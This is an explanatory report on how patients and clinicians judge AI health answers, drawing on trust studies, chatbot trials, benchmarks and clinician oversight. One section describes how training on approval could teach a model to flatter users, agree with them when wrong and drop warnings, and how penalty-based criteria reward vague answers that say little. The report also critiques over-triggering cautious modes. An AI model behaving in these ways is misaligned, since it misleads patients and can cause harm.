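Patients may also see their doctor consult an AI. *When AI Disagrees* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied how this affects trust. The researchers recruited 135 US adults for an online session about stress with a chatbot that played a human doctor called Dr. Alex. Dr. Alex discussed what was troubling them, recommended cognitive behavioural therapy (a talking therapy that works on unhelpful thoughts and habits) and offered to consult an AI assistant called CareBot. CareBot then either agreed or disagreed with the doctor.

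When CareBot agreed with the doctor, participants found the recommendation more credible but thought the doctor lazier. When it disagreed, they saw more medical uncertainty, which lowered their trust in the doctor. The university's report, *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026), instead attributes the impression of laziness to disagreement. The journal abstract is more reliable, and its version makes sense, because a doctor whose AI gives the same answer may seem to have let the AI do the work.

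The simulated doctor, Dr. Alex, could use the same approach with everyone, while human doctors would vary in warmth, wording and thoroughness from one patient to the next. This makes differences in trust easier to trace to CareBot's verdict. But participants had no history with Dr. Alex. A patient who has seen the same physician for ten years has many other reasons to trust or doubt them, and may care little about one disagreement with a piece of software. A dispute over therapy for everyday stress is also much less frightening than one over a possible tumour.

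More than half of the participants found Dr. Alex human-like, and according to Tutella, CareBot's verdict had effects only among those participants. The effects could therefore be at least as strong with a real doctor, but the researchers did not control how human-like Dr. Alex seemed to each person. People who saw Dr. Alex as human-like may also differ from the others in how readily they trust anyone.

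Tutella also reports the researchers' advice to clinicians. One suggestion is to explain why the AI might be wrong, for example because its data came mostly from white Western patients and this patient is not one of them. This gives patients a reason they can weigh. Another is to convey the disagreement indirectly, by saying that a tool has highlighted a few points worth exploring together. Leaving out that the AI disagreed may protect trust, but it fits poorly with most Americans' wish to be told when AI plays a part in their diagnosis.

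### Does asking AI weaken trust in one's own doctor?

The best recent evidence on patients' own use suggests otherwise. For *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ding and Wang (2026) interviewed 48 people in China who had used AI to interpret symptoms, then surveyed 546 others. Most interviewees said AI had strengthened their trust in physicians or left it unchanged. For some, the AI had reached the same conclusion as the doctor, while for others it explained reasoning that a short appointment had left unclear, which made them less inclined to suspect the doctor of overprescribing.

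In the survey, people who thought more highly of AI's explanations also tended to trust physicians more. This does not show that AI caused the trust, since some people may rate both chatbots and doctors generously. Everyone in the survey had seen a health professional in the previous six months, so it left out people who had stopped going because they preferred AI, whose trust in doctors is most in question.

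Disagreement between an AI and a physician could still damage a patient's trust in that physician. An AI suggested that one patient's pain might be shingles, but the first physician saw no rash and recommended a breast examination. The patient trusted this physician less after a second one confirmed that shingles could cause such pain and no breast problem turned up. However, the patient kept seeking medical care and did not lose confidence in doctors generally.

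Alemdar and colleagues found that patients in Türkiye with newly diagnosed cancer trusted the chatbot more when its answers matched their physician's and less when they conflicted. In the Penn State experiment, by contrast, people used the AI to judge a doctor they had just met. Whether patients doubt the AI or the doctor when the two disagree probably depends on how well they know the doctor and how serious the illness is, though no study has varied both.

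The people most likely to turn from doctors to AI may be those who already distrust medicine. In Landrum and colleagues' experiment, participants who were more sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less competent. Earlier research links such scepticism with delayed visits and having no regular doctor. If these people trust an AI, it could persuade them to seek care, but a doctor would also be less likely to catch its mistakes.

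### Compared with a doctor, or with no care at all

Clinicians worry most that patients will wait too long to seek care because an AI answer sounded reassuring, or will draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate one. The risk of misreading is one reason many physicians oppose patients using AI to interpret scans and biopsies. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* describes a ChatGPT user who went to hospital with bromism, a poisoning caused by too much bromide, after following advice on cutting down on salt. This single case shows that such harm is possible, but it can't show how common it is.

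In a Physicians Foundation survey reported in TechTarget's *Docs say medical misinformation is on the rise* (2026), 48 per cent of physicians named social media as the biggest driver of medical misinformation and 3 per cent named AI chatbots, though a third said that AI frequently contributes to it. Of those surveyed, 43 per cent were not at all confident that their patients knew how to find reliable health information online. Clinicians who share this doubt may accept patients using AI to prepare questions but not to decide whether to come in.

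Yet that decision is one of the main things people use AI for. *CARE-Bench* cites KFF's finding that, for 41 per cent of people who use AI for health information, a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. Many also lacked easy access to a doctor. KFF found that 19 per cent of these users gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18 per cent gave the lack of a regular one. The policy group Texas 2036 reports from the same poll that 40 per cent of uninsured adults had used AI for health information, compared with 31 per cent of insured adults.

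Ding and Wang argue that AI should be judged against what patients would otherwise rely on. The people they interviewed used it for symptoms that were uncomfortable but not clearly serious, often at night or when they could not get time off work. They compared it with web searches, which had frightened some of them with unlikely diseases, or with deciding on very little information. AI also led one participant to go to hospital by warning against delay, when they had assumed the problem would pass.

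Advice with the same error rate can therefore help one person and harm another. In the high-risk breathing cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash recommended suitable care 72 per cent of the time and too little care 16 per cent of the time. Someone who would otherwise have stayed at home stands to gain from the suitable advice and loses little when the model recommends too little care. Someone who would have gone straight to a doctor gains little from the suitable advice and could be harmed by a recommendation of too little care. Clinicians mostly see the second kind of patient, or those for whom the advice went wrong, and don't see the people AI helped at home.

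The claim that AI assistants are better than nothing for people who lack access to care still needs evidence. In the Oxford study, participants who used chatbots did no better than a control group who could use whatever sources they normally would. Newer models might help more, but that control group was not made up of people who lacked access to care. A fairer test would offer an assistant to a random half of a group of uninsured patients and follow everyone for several months, recording who sought care, how soon, and whether they needed it.

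## How can one assistant meet both sets of expectations?

Patients and clinicians often care about different parts of the same answer. A patient wants to know in plain words what to do next, while a clinician looks for the warning that makes the next step safe. One reply can usually include both. Researchers have proposed several ways to produce such replies but have tested only some. One test suggests that a change patients like can lower the scores clinicians give.

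### Four proposals for a diabetes assistant

Chen and colleagues end their diabetes study with four design proposals, based on the physicians' scores and on interviews with both groups. They did not build or test any of these proposals.

One proposal is for the assistant to sort questions by type before answering, according to whether they concern facts, lifestyle, medication, symptoms, complications or emotional support. It would simply explain a factual point, such as what HbA1c is (a measure of average blood sugar over two to three months). For questions about medication or symptoms, it would show its sources, ask for missing details and offer a way to reach a clinician. The proposal treats these questions differently because physicians scored factual answers well above answers about medication. Different models could also handle different tasks. For example, ERNIE Bot's step-by-step style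 might suit instructions on injecting insulin, if something else supplied the safety conditions it tended to leave out.

When the risk is high, the assistant would switch to a protective mode. The triggers include words about changing a dose, drug names, insulin adjustment, severe or ambiguous symptoms, very low or high blood sugar, kidney or heart disease, and complications such as nerve damage. In this mode, the assistant would explain why the answer depends on the patient's circumstances, give general information instead of personal treatment instructions, and direct the patient to a clinician if necessary.

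These triggers are easy to program but would go off too often. Any drug name would set them off, so the assistant would treat "Does metformin cause wind?" the same way as "Can I double my metformin?" One physician in the study accepted AI explaining how a drug works and objected only when a patient asked about changing the dose or the drug. Up to 28 of the 66 questions the physicians scored could have set off the protective mode, although the researchers had deliberately included risky ones. If four answers in ten carry the same caution, patients may stop noticing it. The triggers would also miss a patient with kidney disease who asks about a ketogenic diet without mentioning their kidneys. A better rule would reserve the protective mode for treatment decisions and urgent symptoms, and have the assistant ask about the conditions that matter most.

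Chen and colleagues also want the assistant to personalise its advice within stated limits. With consent, it would use data from wearable devices, symptom logs and medication history. It would state what information it has about the patient, what is missing and which decisions are too serious to automate. One physician wanted an assistant that could say, "Because this patient has nephropathy [kidney damage], avoid high-protein diets." This proposal has the best support in the study, since both groups complained about generic advice. Consumer assistants that read medical records already do part of this, but records can be out of date, so the assistant should also show which entries it used.

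For patients in distress, the assistant would acknowledge the feeling, explain that it is common, suggest practical ways to cope and offer a way to contact a person. One physician complained that AI answers a terrified patient with "checkbox lines" about staying positive. However, the proposed sequence could also become a template, like the one Gueorguieva and colleagues found in most AI replies to distressed people. The most useful addition is probably the way to contact a person, as long as that person can respond.

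### Preparing patients for a visit

Researchers at Google have tested a structured conversation in a task that both patients and clinicians accept. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 866 conversations in which 802 US adults prepared for a medical appointment between November 2025 and May 2026. The researchers randomly assigned participants to versions of a chatbot that all ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and differed only in their hidden instructions.

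The comparison chatbot answered health questions, avoided diagnoses and treatment advice, and kept a summary for the visit. The structured versions had instructions to ask about the patient's situation, explain what might happen at the appointment, answer health questions, suggest questions for the clinician and write a summary. One of the two structured versions gave shorter replies, but the researchers combined their results because they were similar.

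| Measure | Structured chatbot | Comparison chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Patients felt prepared | 73.8% | 57.0% |
| Patients were confident about what to ask | 81.4% | 67.1% |
| Patients were satisfied | 74.0% | 62.0% |
| Clinicians found every step comprehensive | 67.2% | 50.6% |
| Clinicians found the advice suited to the patient | 98.9% | 90.4% |
| Clinicians found every step medically safe | 93.7% | 96.4% |

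The structure raised scores from both groups, and the small difference in safety could be due to chance. But clinicians reviewed 189 structured conversations and rated about five of them as useful without rating them highly for safety and appropriateness. They rated none of the 83 comparison conversations that way. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest increase in risk.

The trial also measured how prepared people felt, but gathered little evidence on how their visits went. Only 59 participants reported seeing a clinician in the following two weeks, and about 70 per cent of those in each group had raised the topics they prepared. Patients returned surveys for 460 of the 866 conversations. Clinicians reviewed only completed conversations, although 42 per cent had ended early. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the trial.

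Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between patients' and clinicians' scores, and concluded that developers need both. The conclusion is sensible, but the result doesn't show that the scores are unrelated. The researchers tested whether any correlation was stronger than 0.30, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so weaker correlations could exist. Clinicians also gave nearly every conversation a high score for safety, which left little variation for patients' scores to correlate with.

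A list of questions helps only if the patient brings it up. TechTarget's *Can docs integrate AI chatbots into the patient-provider relationship?* cites figures from the booking service Zocdoc showing that 39 per cent of patients feared their doctor would judge them for using AI, while 77 per cent of doctors felt positive about patients using it. Douglas Spotts, a family doctor in Pennsylvania, deals with this by asking patients what they have looked up online and what they have heard from AI.

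### Rewriting answers for patients

Barone and colleagues tested whether different instructions could improve written answers for both groups. In *Can "AI" be a Doctor?* (2026), Barone, Di Serio and colleagues used questions from two sources. One was a set of websites run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where the answers are formal reference texts. The other was iCliniq, an online service where physicians reply to patients' own questions. Four models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mixtral and Med-PaLM 2) produced answers under three sets of instructions:

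- **Formal:** answer as a doctor, in a scientific tone and in the third person.
- **Plain language:** answer in short sentences and common words. The researchers call this the "empathy" prompt, but it does not mention feelings.
- **Rewriting:** make a physician's answer easier to understand and supportive in tone, without changing its meaning or adding information.

Patients rated how much they trusted each answer, how easy it was to understand and how supportive it sounded. Medical experts rated its accuracy, style and precision. Neither group knew who or what had written the answers. The table gives the average scores out of 5 across the four models.

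| Source and version | Experts: accuracy | Experts: style | Experts: precision | Patients: trust | Patients: ease | Patients: tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, original | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| NIH, formal AI | 4.8 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| NIH, plain-language AI | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| NIH, AI rewrite | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| iCliniq, original | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
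| iCliniq, formal AI | 3.8 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| iCliniq, plain-language AI | 2.1 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| iCliniq, AI rewrite | 3.0 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

Rewriting the NIH texts raised patients' scores by more than two points and lowered experts' scores by less than one. On iCliniq, patients already liked the physicians' replies, so rewriting had little room to improve their scores. If the iCliniq scores are taken at face value, rewriting raised patients' trust by about 0.3 points even though experts found the rewritten replies much less accurate, scoring them 3.0 instead of 5.0.

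However, the expert scores are weak evidence. Each of the four models has an average accuracy score of 3.00 for its iCliniq rewrites, with a standard deviation of 2.83. On a five-point scale, this is possible only if there were two ratings, a 1 and a 5. One expert therefore seems to have rated the rewrites perfectly accurate and the other completely inaccurate. Another figure, an average of 4.00 with the same standard deviation, is impossible on this scale. The paper describes the expert assessment as simulated in one passage and as the work of human professionals elsewhere. It also doesn't report how many patients took part.

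Barone and colleagues conclude that no model surpassed physicians on accuracy, but the experts gave the physicians' original answers full marks, so no model could have scored higher. The rewrites scored up to 0.93 out of 1 on a computer measure of how closely their overall meaning matched the originals, but this measure can miss a wrong dose. A clinic that uses AI to simplify its replies would still need someone to check them against the originals.

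Patients rated plain-language answers to the NIH questions a full point higher for supportive tone than formal ones, though the instructions were only to write more simply. Part of that gap comes from the formal prompt, which required a stiffer style than most chatbots use. Still, people seem to find an answer kinder when they can understand it, and clinicians are unlikely to object to short sentences.

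### One question, three replies

The following example is invented. A patient with type 2 diabetes writes that their blood sugar has been about 9.5 mmol/L (170 mg/dL) every morning this week, which is above the usual target, and asks whether to take an extra tablet at night. A reassuring reply that many patients would like might read:

> I'm sorry your morning readings are worrying you, and well done for checking them. This is very common, and it usually means your evening dose isn't lasting through the night. You could try one extra tablet with dinner for a week, which should bring the number down.

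The reply is warm, short and easy to act on. But it assumes a cause, and it recommends a higher dose without establishing which drug the patient takes. A cautious clinician might prefer this one:

> High fasting glucose may reflect the dawn phenomenon, rebound hyperglycaemia after overnight hypoglycaemia, missed doses, diet, illness or insufficient medication. Dose adjustment depends on kidney function, other medicines and the risk of hypoglycaemia. Any change to your medication should be discussed with your physician first.

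Nothing in this reply is wrong, but the patient may not understand it and still doesn't know what to do tonight. A combined reply could meet both sets of needs:

> Please don't take an extra tablet yet. High morning readings have several causes, and some diabetes tablets could worsen one of them, low blood sugar during the night. Which tablet do you take, and have you ever had kidney problems? For the next three nights, check your sugar at bedtime, at about 3 a.m. and when you wake up. Send the readings to your clinic this week and ask whether your dose should change. If you can't reach the clinic, ask a pharmacist. If a reading is below 4 mmol/L (70 mg/dL), or you feel shaky, sweaty or confused, have some fruit juice or glucose tablets, check again after 15 minutes and phone the clinic that day. If you are very drowsy or can't stop vomiting, get emergency help. It's discouraging to see a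 high number every morning when you're trying to look after yourself. These readings will help your clinic find out why.

The combined reply answers the question in its first sentence because people dislike answers that are slow to get to the point. It also explains why the patient shouldn't take the extra tablet, since many caregivers in the study by Huang and colleagues wanted reasons. The questions about the tablet and the kidneys come early because a patient may not read to the end. The rest of the advice is safe even if the patient never answers them.

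This reply includes the 3 a.m. check, which a physician in the diabetes study found missing from an AI answer. Instead of "Ask your doctor," the reply lists readings to send and a question to send with them. Its warning gives a number and some symptoms because another physician complained that AI tells patients to test four times a day but doesn't tell them to test when they feel dizzy. The only sentence of sympathy refers to the patient's own situation.

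The combined reply is about 170 words long, more than twice the length that the weight-loss surgery patients seemed to prefer. An assistant could show the opening paragraph and the warning first, and offer the rest on request. If it could see the patient's record, it could also check that the listed tablet was still correct instead of asking for its name. Patients who wanted permission to take the tablet tonight would probably still rate the reassuring reply higher.

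### Who decides what a good answer is?

Physicians set most of OpenAI's standard for health answers. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians helped build the company's 2025 test, which has 5,000 realistic conversations and 48,562 scoring criteria. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, GPT-4.1 checks each answer against the criteria, which cover accuracy, completeness, communication, understanding of context and following instructions.

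The newer tests also rely on experts. HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, covers consultations, documentation and medical research, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership). GPT-5.4 outscored physicians who had unlimited time and internet access, according to *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* (The Decoder). Because the test measures help for clinicians, a high score is little evidence that a patient would understand the answer. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a test for mental health conversations that the company developed with more than 80 licensed experts.

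These choices affect the public because companies use such tests to decide whether a model is good enough. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* that OpenAI used its own health evaluations to show that the free model, GPT-5.5 Instant, performs about as well as the company's most advanced models. AI can also write the criteria. A prompt in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) tells a model to list "everything a physician would care about" in a medical answer, but not what the patient would care about.

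Physicians don't share a single standard either. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. Physicians disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases overall, 26 per cent for criteria about emergency referrals, and 30 per cent, the highest rate, for criteria about seeking more context. A patient-facing assistant also finds it especially hard to decide whether to ask another question or send someone to hospital.

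Physicians disagreed in 28 per cent of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked information, and in about 13 per cent where it was clear. Genuine medical uncertainty made almost no difference. An assistant that asks for missing details might therefore give answers that are better for the patient and easier for clinicians to agree on. The effect on agreement would probably be small, since missing information explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement.

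Patients can't set the whole standard alone, because some criteria require medical training. Huang and colleagues removed such criteria, including how harmful an answer might be, before they surveyed caregivers. But patients are the best judges of whether they understood an answer, whether it addressed their question and whether they could carry out the advice, which clinicians often have to guess.

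*PatientAgentBench* (2026) combines the two kinds of criteria. Its safety rules come from clinicians, and its helpfulness score includes empathy and respect for the patient's preferences. A critical error, such as missing the symptoms of an emergency or inventing patient data, brings the lowest score, 1. This is safer than the 120-point scale in the diabetes study, where clear writing could offset dangerous advice. However, evaluators judge whether a reply respected the patient's preferences, and real patients may disagree with them.

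Developers could also ask patients to read an answer and then explain what they would do next and when they would seek help. An answer would pass only if clinicians found no serious error or omission and most patients explained the advice correctly. This would test whether patients understood the answer, which a satisfaction score can miss.

### The risk of training on one group's approval

Developers can also use ratings to train a model to produce more of the answers that score well. Any blind spot in the ratings then carries over into the model's behavior.

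A model trained only on users' approval would learn what users notice and like, such as warmth, confidence and a plausible reason. Its ratings would not fall if it left out a warning that users had never heard of, and someone harmed a week later would be unlikely to change their rating. The model might also learn to agree with people when they are wrong. Patients in the radiation study preferred an answer that could have led a mother to interrupt breastfeeding for no medical reason, and training on their scores would have rewarded that answer.

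Training only on clinicians' criteria has different risks. If an answer earns points for each item on a long list, the model is rewarded for mentioning everything, even though Huang and colleagues found that extra breadth did little for caregivers' satisfaction. If the criteria mainly penalise errors, the safest strategy is to say very little. In one example from Barone and colleagues, the physician's answer to a question about ibuprofen's side effects mentioned stomach pain, nausea and ulcers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, under the formal instructions, replied that reactions vary, that some people may notice discomfort and that a healthcare provider could clarify what to expect. Experts gave Claude's formal answers to the NIH questions full marks for accuracy, but patients rated them 3.2 out of 5 for ease of understanding.

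Someone who gets such an answer may take the tablets without knowing about the ulcers. A clinician who marks the answer as accurate doesn't see that consequence. Adding patients' ratings to the training would help, but averaging the two groups' scores would let an unsafe answer score well if patients liked it enough. It would be better to use clinicians' judgements to reject unsafe answers first, then use patients' preferences to choose among the rest.

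### What clinician oversight adds

Most patients are more comfortable with AI when a clinician can override it. Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational Medical AI*, tested a close form of oversight at Alan, a French health insurer whose members can message doctors through an app. For three weeks in 2024, Alan offered its AI assistant, Mo, in a random half of the suitable conversations. Before that, Mo had passed 41 per cent of all conversations straight to doctors because they involved insurance, administration or signs of mental distress. The trial did not test how well this routing by type worked.

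A doctor had to review each of Mo's messages within 15 minutes and could hide a message or take over. At the end, the doctor reviewed the whole conversation and wrote to the patient to confirm the advice or add to it. Patients offered Mo rated their satisfaction at 4.58 out of 5, compared with 4.42 among those who talked only to doctors. Trust and empathy scores were almost the same in both groups, even though Mo was clearly labelled as AI.

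The doctor's final message may have done much to maintain that trust, but the trial can't measure its effect because nobody used Mo without a doctor. Patients rated only 20 per cent of the conversations, and Alan funded the study.

The doctors overseeing the chats also did not approve each message before the patient saw it. Replies in the Mo group took a median of about 12 seconds, and patients typically wrote back in about a minute, so a patient could read a message and act on it before the doctor opened it. Clinic tools that draft replies for a clinician to approve avoid this problem, but patients have to wait.

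Lizée and colleagues did not report how much of the doctors' time the reviews took. Mo sent 1,265 messages, about four per conversation. If a doctor needed 30 seconds to check each message and three minutes for the final review and personal note (invented figures), each conversation would take about five minutes of the doctor's time. Mo would save time only when the doctor would otherwise have spent longer. A doctor also had to be available from 9 a.m. to 11 p.m. to meet the 15-minute limit.

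The doctors caught some problems, rating 45 messages as poor and hiding three. They judged none of the 298 completed conversations dangerous overall, though they flagged one for potentially dangerous inaccuracies. But nobody checked their reviews, so the trial can't show what they missed. Even if they missed nothing, zero dangerous conversations in 298 is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 100.

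Other evidence suggests that a single reviewer will miss problems. In the German study, usually only one of the three specialists objected to a flagged answer, so a reviewer picked at random would probably have let it through. Omissions may be the hardest errors to catch, because nothing on the page looks wrong and the reviewer may not know what the patient left out. Researchers could measure how often reviewers notice omissions by removing important warnings from some messages.

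Clinicians' time is probably best spent reviewing answers where a mistake could change treatment, and one of the diabetes physicians wanted a doctor to review such answers. With routing, the assistant could explain HbA1c immediately and hold back only advice about doses for review. In the example above, the patient could get the warning and testing instructions at once, and the decision about the tablet after a clinician had seen the readings.

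This arrangement needs a clinician on duty, but nobody reviews the answers that people get from general chatbots. The chatbot itself therefore has to give the warning, explain when to get urgent help and suggest someone the person can reach, such as a pharmacist.
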